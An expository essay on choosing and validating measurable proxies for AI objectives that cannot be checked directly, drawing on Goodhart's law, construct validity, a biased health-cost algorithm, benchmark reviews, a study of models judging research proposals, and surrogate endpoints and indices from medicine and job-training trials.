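# Choosing Measurable Proxies for AI Objectives That Cannot Be Verified Directly

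## True objectives, proxies and why direct checking fails

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of something they care about but cannot readily observe. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, and governments use gross domestic product as a proxy for welfare. The problem is sharper for anyone who builds an artificial intelligence (AI) system, because training generally means adjusting the system until some number improves, and someone has to decide what that number measures. Regulators face the problem too, since a safety rule has to depend on something an inspector can establish.

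The true objective is what the designer or the public wants the system to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) define the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that guides training. Their main example is a self-driving car. The true objective is to drive safely and comfortably, but nobody knows how to write that down in full, so engineers may instead reward a model for predicting what human drivers did. Suppose model A predicts ordinary driving on wide roads a little better than model B but responds worse to rare hazards. Hazards are so rare that they hardly affect the average score, so A scores better even though it is much more dangerous. Scoring both models on collisions in a set of hazardous situations would rank B higher. A proxy in their framework therefore specifies what to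 score, in which situations, and what result counts as good enough.

People use proxies to specify what a system should pursue and to check afterwards whether it succeeded. *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a post from Partnership on AI, which Facebook and Google help to fund, reconstructs how Facebook used a proxy to specify a new goal for its News Feed. Around the end of 2017, the company decided that the feed should do more for users' well-being. It chose "meaningful social interactions" as the proxy, asked a panel of thousands of people what content they found meaningful, trained a model to predict such interactions, and built the predictions into the ranking of posts. Facebook reported that a related change to its video product cut time on the site by about 5%, or some 50 million hours a day. This is decent evidence that the system had begun to pursue something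 different, but not that anyone felt better, and Facebook published no evaluation of whether they did.

Developers can use the same measure to train a system and to check it, but the check is then weak, just as an exam is weak when pupils have practised on the same paper. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua recommend checking a system against requirements that were not used to train it.

### Obstacles to direct checking

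Direct checking works for some objectives, but not for most. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, a sound proof checker tests exactly what the designer wants, so the proxy can match the objective.

The outcome often arrives too late. Eedi, a company with an online maths platform, ran a trial with 3,448 pupils in twenty schools over two school years and, by its own account, saw results only after twelve months. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online-learning organisation Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Khan Academy made the tutor open by default in January 2026, during the trial, and redesigned it more broadly afterwards. By the time the results were ready, they applied largely to a version of the tutor that schools were ceasing to use.

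Direct checking is also expensive. The Tennessee trial needed 53 randomised groups of pupils and a district willing to withhold the software from some grades, all to evaluate a programme that costs about $15 per pupil per year. A developer might pay for such a study once or twice, but could hardly do so for every model update.

Some objectives could not be checked directly even with more time and money. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives "academic success" and "quality of care" as examples of latent constructs, meaning concepts that no data record directly. Colleges count graduations and hospitals count readmissions because those figures are available, but a patient who dies at home never counts as a readmission. People may also disagree about what the concept includes. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment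 Problem* (2026) points out that every metric reflects a decision about which errors matter and to whom.

The remaining obstacle is the evaluator's limited expertise. A model can write code that passes every supplied test but has a subtle bug that appears only on an input nobody tried. A client who cannot read code can judge it only by the tests, while a specialist might find the bug. The obstacle is therefore more serious for some evaluators than others, and it presumably grows as AI systems take on work that few people could do themselves.

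*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* argues that checking a proxy for a complex objective is circular. Measuring how far the proxy departs from the true objective requires a reliable measure of that gap, and anyone who had one would use it to build a better proxy. This seems broadly right for latent and disputed concepts. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) likewise acknowledges that validation cannot show that a measure captures a latent concept perfectly and can only supply evidence for preferring one candidate to another. The circularity argument is weaker when an objective is hard to check because of delay, expense or missing expertise. A check that is too slow or expensive for daily use can still be run once, on a sample, to measure how far the proxy departs from the objective.

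### Three ways a proxy can relate to its objective

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes three kinds of proxy, which fail in different ways. Suppose *n* features of the world affect how good an outcome is, and a true utility function assigns a value to every combination of them. A subset proxy depends on only *k* of those features, where *k* is less than *n*. For example, step count as a proxy for health covers walking but leaves out diet, sleep and many other factors.

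A proxy may instead cover every relevant feature but combine them in a simpler formula. If the true value is α*x* + β*y* and nobody knows the weights α and β, the proxy might be *x* + *y*. This can misrank options. Suppose the true value is 3*x* + *y*. An option with *x* = 4 and *y* = 2 is worth 14, and an option with *x* = 2 and *y* = 5 is worth 11. The proxy scores them 6 and 7, so it ranks the worse option first.

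Finally, the proxy may be an entirely different quantity that people measure because it has tended to move with the one they care about. *proxymate* (2026), which describes software that Meta uses to diagnose proxies in its product experiments, warns that even a strongly correlated proxy can give systematically biased estimates of the outcome that matters. A correlation across people does not establish that whatever raises the proxy also raises the objective. For example, giving people running shoes may not make them fitter, even if people who own running shoes are fitter than average.

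The best-known warning about proxies, Goodhart's law, came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, and each tended to pick the measure of money with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for whichever measure a country had made its target. At a conference in Sydney that year, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any pattern observed in past statistics is liable to break down once the authorities use it "for control purposes". He later wrote in *Goodhart’s law* (2018) that he had meant this as a throwaway line and had based it on only limited observations. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’*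 (1997), an essay on audit in British universities.

Goodhart's law covers at least two problems. One is gaming, which means raising a score without the improvement it is meant to show. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) recounts an example from colonial Hanoi, where French officials offered a bounty for every rat's tail in 1902. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but live rats without tails began to appear around the city, and some people started breeding rats. The other problem is over-optimisation, which can happen without any cheating. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes it as using a metric to improve a system to the point where further optimisation is useless or harmful. Neither outcome is certain. John and colleagues stress that proxy and goal usually diverge, but often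 only partially, and the conditions under which pursuing a proxy does real damage are a separate mathematical question.

### An AI tutor and four ways to measure it

A hypothetical school district buys an AI tutor to teach algebra to thirteen-year-olds. It wants them to understand algebra well enough that, a year later and without the tutor, they can solve an unfamiliar problem and explain why the method works. Every obstacle to direct checking is present. The outcome is a year away, and a proper comparison with pupils who had no tutor would be expensive. Teachers disagree about what understanding includes, and few pupils or parents can judge whether an explanation was good. Even an exam a year later would only sample what the district cares about. Meanwhile, the vendor can supply four measures almost immediately: time in the app, star ratings from pupils, the score on a test the following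 week, and an index, which is a single score that a model computes from 40 signals in the tutor's logs.

Time in the app is a correlated proxy and has some value. Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains in their trial came mostly in the second year, when pupils practised most. But total minutes do not show whether a pupil is thinking or just clicking. Although 96% of pupils messaged the AI tutor at least once, the median pupil sent it nothing on two-thirds of practice days, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gains in achievement were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor. Still, almost anyone can understand the measure, and a teacher can compare the vendor's figure with the timetable.

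Star ratings show whether pupils liked the tutor, which affects whether they keep using it, but they seem to be poor evidence of lasting learning. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied college students randomly assigned to professors and found that student evaluations predicted achievement in the current course but were poor predictors of achievement in later courses. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, found that a more active workshop was associated with greater knowledge and confidence but not with better evaluations, though only 39 students completed the questionnaire. Students do not seem to underrate demanding teaching consistently enough for ratings to be corrected for it. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they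 learned more from active sessions than from lectures, whereas undergraduates in an earlier experiment felt they learned more from lectures. Anyone with the raw ratings can check the average, but it does not show what pupils meant by the ratings they gave.

A large advantage of a test the following week is that pupils must do the algebra without help. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to the language model GPT-4 did better in practice but worse in a later exam without it. In their own experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils, some had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. This rule raised the share who reached that mark by 28.7 percentage points but produced no clear gain on a test about a week later. A district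 that looked only at progress inside the app would have judged the rule a great success.

The weekly test is closest to a subset proxy because it measures unaided problem-solving on recent material but not whether the ability lasts. Carrell and West found that when professors' students did well in the initial mathematics course, those students did significantly worse in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. It is not known whether the same is true of AI tutors, but if it is, a district that chooses its tutor by next week's score may choose the wrong one. The score itself is easy to check, since a teacher can re-mark the papers and a parent can read the questions and object to them.

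The 40-signal index could in principle cover much more, such as whether a pupil persists after an error or stops needing hints. It combines features of all three kinds of proxy because it has many ingredients, a simplified formula, and signals that only correlate with understanding. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a similar set of measures. Classifiers pick out "learning moments" from students' conversations, graders score them, and further graders follow the same student over time. The set also includes standard tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking. OpenAI developed these measures after a trial with over 300 college students. Those with access to its study mode scored roughly 15% higher than a control group in microeconomics, but in neuroscience the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI concluded that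 short-term exams miss what matters most, which is whether gains last.

Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* questions both the validity of and the intentions behind a measure that a vendor invents to show that its own product works. Doubts about intentions are not evidence that the measure is bad, and OpenAI is testing it with the University of Tartu, Stanford and nearly 20,000 students in Estonia, and says it intends to release it publicly. But the study runs for several months, less than a year. OpenAI also plans to use the results to improve its models, so it would be using the same measure to set the goal and to check whether the goal has been met. A parent who wanted to recompute a child's score on the district's index would need the logs, the model and the means to run it, and even then might not learn why one child got 71 and another 64.

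The district's choice among these measures raises three questions that apply to any proxy for an objective nobody can verify directly. Does the proxy track the objective? Does it still track the objective once the vendor starts training the tutor to score higher on it? Is it acceptable to impose the proxy on people who cannot inspect it?

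## Testing whether a proxy measures what it is meant to measure

Nobody can observe a pupil's understanding of algebra, but the school district can gather evidence on whether the vendor's measures track it. Psychologists developed methods for this because intelligence and personality can't be observed either. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought those methods to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*. They think people in the field too often treat a concept and the number that stands for it as the same thing. To measure an unobservable concept, or construct, a researcher defines it, writes down how they assume the observable data depend on it, and tests that assumption before anyone uses the results.

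### Assumptions behind a score

Even measuring someone's height involves assumptions. Each reading from a ruler is *h* + ε, where *h* is the true height and ε is an error. If the errors average to zero, the mean of many readings approaches *h*. Errors in the heights people report on dating websites don't average to zero, because people exaggerate, men more often than women and by larger amounts. Collecting more of these reports would not remove the error.

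For a construct such as socioeconomic status, researchers must also decide what to observe. The simplest model sets status equal to income, which understates the status of a wealthy artist with low earnings. Measuring income can go wrong too. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit that assessed income over a rolling one-month period. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit money they needed.

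The assumption behind the tutor's weekly test might look like this:

*y* = *au* + *br* + *e*

Here *y* is a pupil's score, *u* is understanding of algebra, *r* is reading ability and *e* is random error. The district wants *a* to be large, *b* close to zero and *e* small. It cannot estimate *a* directly because it never observes *u*. But it can predict what patterns should appear in other data if the test measures understanding, and then check for them.

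*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, links random errors to poor reliability and systematic errors to poor validity. Reliability is easier to check. Many American school districts estimate a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores, and one New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. The district could check the reliability of the tutor's weekly test by giving pupils two versions a few days apart. Similar scores would suggest that the test is reliable, but they wouldn't show that it measures the right thing, because a test of reading speed might give similar scores too.

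### Four kinds of evidence for validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, including whether the scores look plausible and what happens when people use them. The four most useful for choosing a proxy are content, convergent, discriminant and predictive validity.

A measure has content validity if it covers the whole construct and nothing else. The district would first have to settle on a definition, since its teachers disagree about whether understanding includes being able to explain a method. If it decides that it does, the weekly test lacks content validity if pupils only have to give answers. The 40-signal index might include explanations, but it might also include typing speed, which isn't part of the definition. How the index combines its signals also matters. If it adds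 them up, a pupil who is very persistent but cannot explain anything could get the same score as one who understands the work.

Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other, better-established measures of the same construct. The district could ask experienced teachers to interview 100 pupils about algebra and compare their judgements with the index. Jacobs and Wallach quote a dilemma here: people distrust a new measure that differs from the old one, but a new measure that matches it exactly is probably unnecessary. The second half seems wrong for proxies, because an index that gave the same results as an hour-long interview with almost no effort would be extremely useful.

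A more serious problem is that two measures can agree because they share the same fault. Suppose the index and the interview each depend on understanding and reading ability, with weights *a*₁ and *b*₁ for the index and *a*₂ and *b*₂ for the interview. If understanding and reading ability are uncorrelated and the random errors are independent, the covariance between the two measures is

*a*₁*a*₂ Var(*u*) + *b*₁*b*₂ Var(*r*).

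This can be large even if *a*₁ and *a*₂ are both zero, meaning that neither measure captures any understanding. Comparing a proxy with another poorly tested proxy can therefore create false confidence.

Testing for discriminant validity helps with this problem by checking that a measure correlates with a different construct only as much as the two constructs are related. The district would expect some correlation between algebra and reading. But if the index tracked reading scores more closely than it tracked the teachers' interviews, or if it fell whenever a pupil had a slow internet connection, it would probably be measuring the wrong thing.

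Predictive validity is the extent to which a measure predicts relevant outcomes that were not used to construct it. For the tutor, the obvious outcome is how well students solve unfamiliar problems without help a year later. This differs from the usual test in machine learning, which is whether a model can predict the same kind of data for people who were not in its training data. An index could predict next week's app activity almost perfectly and still be useless for predicting students' algebra performance a year later.

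The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained in 1955 how such tests fit together. *The Measurement Revolution?* describes their approach: theory implies a network of relationships between the construct and other things, and each relationship that holds narrows the range of plausible measures. A failed prediction is harder to interpret. If the index does not predict algebra performance a year later, the index may be poor, or pupils may have understood the material and then forgotten it. The review also distinguishes between how a construct is defined and how well that definition is carried out. The district might reasonably decide that persisting after an error is a sign of understanding, and then find that the vendor's classifier often mistakes random guessing for persistence. Labelling a sample of logs by hand would reveal the classifier's mistakes, but not whether the definition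 was right.

### Health costs in place of health needs

A well-known failure of construct validity in an algorithm comes from American health care. Many health systems there use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most from programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that the patients with the highest costs had the greatest needs.

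The researchers had the scores, medical records and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also showed more signs of uncontrolled illness than white patients with the same score.

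The algorithm predicted costs accurately, as its developers intended, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, largely because of unequal access to care. Predicted cost therefore understated Black patients' need for care relative to that of white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues measured the size of the disparity by simulating a programme without it. They replaced relatively healthy white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until no such swaps remained. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital should not expect the same result from simply retraining the algorithm.

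In a separate test of retraining, the researchers used the same kind of data to train models to predict three different quantities: total costs, avoidable costs such as those from emergency visits, and the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients. Changing the prediction target to a combination of health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

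This is strong evidence that the choice of label caused much of the problem, because the label changed while the data stayed much the same. It is weaker evidence that chronic conditions are the right measure of need. A condition usually enters a patient's record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so the new label may also miss illnesses in people with poor access to care. If so, the true disparity was larger than the study found.

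Jacobs and Wallach use the case to show how validity tests could have exposed the problem. Costs reflect access to care as well as health, which is a failure of content validity. Black patients made up only about 18% of those the algorithm selected, a lower share than expected given American health disparities, which suggests poor discriminant validity. Predictive validity was also poor, because health status was not part of the algorithm's output and patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy. The usual machine-learning check would have revealed little wrong, because the algorithm predicted costs accurately.

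They make a related criticism of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its developer defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and counts false arrests as crimes. This label is harder to correct than health costs were, because offending has no obvious equivalent of a medical record. COMPAS scores would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, but for the reason given above, this would be weak evidence of validity.

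The school district should therefore ask what the vendor trained its 40-signal index to predict. If it was next week's test score, another 40 signals might improve the prediction without making the index a better measure of lasting understanding.

### Gaps in the validation of AI benchmarks

Developers compare language models using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks claim to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness, so construct validity matters a great deal. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers. The reviewers used keywords to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing to 2,189, then used a language model to screen out papers that did not fit. Twenty-nine experts checked the remaining 522 and recorded how each of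 the 445 that qualified defined its concept, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% chose their test items solely because the data were easy to obtain, and another 27% chose them partly for that reason. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the other papers could not easily tell whether a small lead was real. Bean and colleagues found some evidence of construct validity in 53.4% of the papers, but they counted fairly weak evidence, such as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. About 35% compared their benchmark with others that test similar abilities.

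The coding behind these figures was only moderately reliable. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies had released without peer review, and it stopped at 2024. Small differences between the percentages probably mean little, but it would take a lot of coding errors to overturn the finding that most papers did no statistical testing.

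One of their examples shows why validity depends on the claim as well as the test. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths word problems designed to probe "informal reasoning", but solving them also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models do noticeably worse on new questions of a similar kind, which suggests that some of the original questions were in their training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths, but they are more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning, even though a developer could quote the same score in support of either claim.

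Predictive validity is also difficult to establish for general measures of ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes an index that combines results from many benchmarks. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee. The index may still rank models well, since the best available model could fall short of that standard, but a top score is not enough to conclude that a model can do this particular job.

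### When expert judgement is the only standard

The health study could compare costs with medical records, but for some objectives the best available standard is expert judgment. One example is whether a research proposal is worth pursuing, because most proposals are never carried out, and even when a project is completed, its value may not be clear for years.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

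Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues then looked only at judgements that a researcher had revised after discussion and felt strongly confident about. Researchers from the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion, agreed with these 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues credit both the discussion and the confidence filter, but the filter seems to have mattered more. Across all confidence levels, agreement after discussion was 49%, slightly lower than before. Among strongly confident judgements it rose from 59% to 68%, but the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons, so this increase could be partly due to chance.

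For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimated that other researchers would agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. Often no single other researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines scores from different people. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, the figure is 83%.

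The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. Most of the others scored close to chance, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the leaders on general benchmarks of how well models carry out tasks. Fable 5 was also the only model that improved with more reasoning effort in both formats tested, rising from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort in the standard format. Each model's score was uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the benchmark cannot reliably rank models with similar scores.

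Part of the gap arises because models gave a lot of weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although both they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. Fable 5 matched 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same one. Removing the question from view improved models' results on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. The models' judgements therefore lacked discriminant validity, since they partly measured responsiveness when they were supposed to measure quality.

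A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers in *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?* could discuss their judgements while the models could not. One of the paper's authors accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The short time seems a more important limitation, because both the researchers and the models may have had too little time to reach a considered opinion.

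It is tempting to read 77% as the researchers' accuracy, but it is only their rate of agreement. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer, that each researcher finds it with probability *p*, and that their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

This equals 0.77 when *p* is about 0.87. A perfect judge would then match the benchmark's labels only 87% of the time, because the other 13% of the labels would be wrong. A model that matched 60% of the labels would be right about 64% of the time. The same formula applied to the initial 53% agreement gives each researcher an accuracy of about 62%.

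The assumption that the researchers make mistakes independently is doubtful, because all ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre and may share opinions about which methods are promising. Shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy, so the researchers could be less accurate than these figures suggest, and agreement data alone cannot show whether they are.

The reasons experts disagree therefore partly determine what validation can show. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time and clearer writing would probably resolve most of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Running the experiment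 could settle many of these. But 21% arose because researchers gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. These disagreements may have no correct answer for a measure to capture, and basing a benchmark on one researcher's preference means choosing a set of values. Averaging the researchers' scores also means choosing one, though perhaps one that more of them could accept.

Removing the disputed cases makes the labels more consistent but changes what the benchmark measures. TASTE covers pairs in which at least one researcher thought the difference was large and obvious. A high score on these pairs would be limited evidence that a model could help with close decisions, which may be where a research manager mostly needs help. The same caution applies to a developer who uses a model judge as a training reward.

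Other measures of "research taste" give very different results. *TasteVal* (2026) measures it as compute efficiency, or roughly how much a researcher gets out of a fixed amount of computing power. Its human baseline is the best of at least two experts' attempts at each task, after the experts were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, but the best model still beat it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. An obvious weakness of this test is that it would penalize a model for an excellent idea nobody else had. In political economy, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published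 work but mostly failed to choose better questions.

If these tests all measured one ability, a model's results on them should broadly agree. Some of the disagreement may come from flaws in the tests or from the different fields and models they cover. But one would also expect this pattern if designing an efficient experiment and choosing a worthwhile question were separate abilities. In that case, a single score for research taste would hide the difference, and a laboratory deciding what to delegate to a model would do better to measure the two separately.

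## Combining early signals into an index of a later outcome

A school district that wants pupils to understand algebra a year from now usually has to choose a tutor well before then. It could use the records of earlier pupils to find which early signals went with good results a year later, and combine those signals into an index. Medical researchers faced the same problem long before AI developers did, and one of their trials shows why a signal that predicts the outcome well may still be a bad guide to a treatment's effect.

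### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

In a clinical trial, a surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about. Cancer researchers often measure tumour size instead of survival, because most patients may survive the first months whichever drug they take.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict condition for a valid surrogate. Let *W* be the treatment (1 for the drug and 0 for a placebo), *S* the surrogate and *Y* the outcome. Prentice required that

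*Y* ⊥ *W* | *S*,

which means that *Y* is independent of *W* given *S*. Once a doctor knows a patient's tumour size, learning which drug the patient took should not change the doctor's estimate of their survival. A surrogate can predict survival very well and still fail this condition, because the drug may also affect survival in some other way.

People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die of heart problems, so drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats seemed likely to save lives. Researchers tested this in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), randomising only patients whose irregular beats a drug could suppress. The surrogate, fewer irregular beats, was therefore almost certain to improve. After an average of ten months, NEJM Journal Watch reports, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the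 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo. Researchers also stopped a second trial, of the drug moricizine, early. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, they did so because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit looked unlikely.

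*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses drugs of this kind to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and people with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen because two positive correlations don't guarantee a third. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, points out that tall people and well-coordinated people are both better at basketball, but very tall people tend to be less coordinated than moderately tall ones.

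The paradox can arise because the treatment affects the outcome directly. In a simple linear case,

total effect = *γτ* + *δ*,

where *τ* is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, *γ* is how much the outcome improves for each unit of improvement in the surrogate, and *δ* is everything the treatment does by other routes. If *δ* is negative and larger than *γτ*, the treatment does harm however good the surrogate looks. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of a drug with a long-term risk of lethal toxicity. If the risk grows in proportion to the benefit that comes through the surrogate, improving the surrogate may not lengthen anyone's life.

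A hidden common cause can also produce the paradox. Damaged heart muscle, for example, might both cause irregular beats and kill the patient. Irregular beats would then predict death, but suppressing them would not repair the muscle, so *γ* would be zero and even a slightly toxic drug would do more harm than good. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that the statistical model behind Prentice's criteria does not account for such common causes. When the CAST researchers published their analysis of the deaths, they still did not know why the drugs had caused them.

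### The surrogate index

If one surrogate misses part of a treatment's effect, using several may catch more of it. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) describe a school programme that raises adult earnings by improving maths, language and social skills. A maths test alone would miss the effects through language and social skills. They also imagine a company that judges advertisements by clicks, because in the past people who clicked often went on to buy. A clickbait advertisement would get many clicks but no sales. Also measuring how long people spend on the website after clicking would probably distinguish it from an advertisement that leads to sales. They expect that using several tests would similarly reduce the problem of teachers "teaching to the test".

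Their method needs two sets of data. A trial records who received the treatment and what their early signals were, but has not run long enough to record the outcome. A separate set of older records contains the early signals and the outcome, but not the treatment. Analysts use the older records to predict the outcome from the early signals *S* and from background characteristics *X*, such as age. That prediction is the surrogate index:

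*μ*(*S*, *X*) = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*, records],

where E[ ] means the average. They then calculate the index for everyone in the trial and compare the treated group with the control group.

The difference between the groups equals the treatment's effect on the eventual outcome if three assumptions hold. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same background characteristics, who got the treatment has nothing to do with how they would have fared with or without it. A properly randomised trial guarantees this. In symbols, with *Y*(1) and *S*(1) for what would happen to a person with the treatment and *Y*(0) and *S*(0) for what would happen without it,

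*W* ⊥ (*Y*(0), *Y*(1), *S*(0), *S*(1)) | *X*, trial.

Surrogacy is Prentice's condition applied to the whole set of signals, so that the treatment gives no further information about the outcome once the signals are known:

*W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*, trial.

Comparability means that the same signals predict the same outcomes in both sets of data. If *P* marks which set a person belongs to,

*P* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*.

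The World Bank's Development Impact blog suggests that Mexican social security data would be a doubtful way to link early employment to later employment for a job training trial in Guatemala.

The derivation is short. Because the trial is randomised, the treatment's effect is the average outcome of the treated group minus that of the control group. The treated group's average can be worked out in two steps, by averaging the outcome among people with the same signals and then averaging over the signals:

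E[*Y* | *W* = 1, trial] = E[ E[*Y* | *S*, *X*, *W* = 1, trial] | *W* = 1, trial ].

Surrogacy allows the analyst to drop "*W* = 1" from the inner average, since the treatment adds nothing once *S* and *X* are known. Comparability allows them to replace "trial" with "records" there. The inner average is now *μ*(*S*, *X*), which the older records supply. Doing the same for the control group and subtracting gives

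effect on *Y* = E[*μ*(*S*, *X*) | *W* = 1, trial] − E[*μ*(*S*, *X*) | *W* = 0, trial].

If the index is a weighted sum of two signals with weights *γ*₁ and *γ*₂, and the treatment changes the signals by *τ*₁ and *τ*₂, the estimated effect is *γ*₁*τ*₁ + *γ*₂*τ*₂. The weights come from how well each signal predicted the outcome in the past, so nobody has to decide by intuition which signal matters more.

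### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a job programme for Californian welfare recipients whose long-term results they already knew. In Riverside County, a randomised trial in the late 1980s compared 4,405 participants with 1,040 people in a control group. Over the next nine years, or 36 quarters, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. The researchers then tried to estimate this effect without using the trial's outcomes beyond the early quarters. Their older records covered 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and they ignored who had received the programme there.

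| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find, so the early gains were large and then faded. Assuming that the first six quarters would continue would have overestimated the effect by more than 80%, while the index came within half a point of the true effect. The index did about as well for earnings. The true effect was $249 a quarter, and the six-quarter index gave $239, compared with $327 for the simple average.

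Every index in the table that used six quarters or more was within about half a point of the true value, which eases the worry that the researchers picked six quarters because they knew the answer. The one-quarter index is more troubling. It was further from the true value than the simple average was, yet its standard error of only 0.3 made it look precise. The standard error covers random variation in the data if the assumptions hold, but not the chance that they fail.

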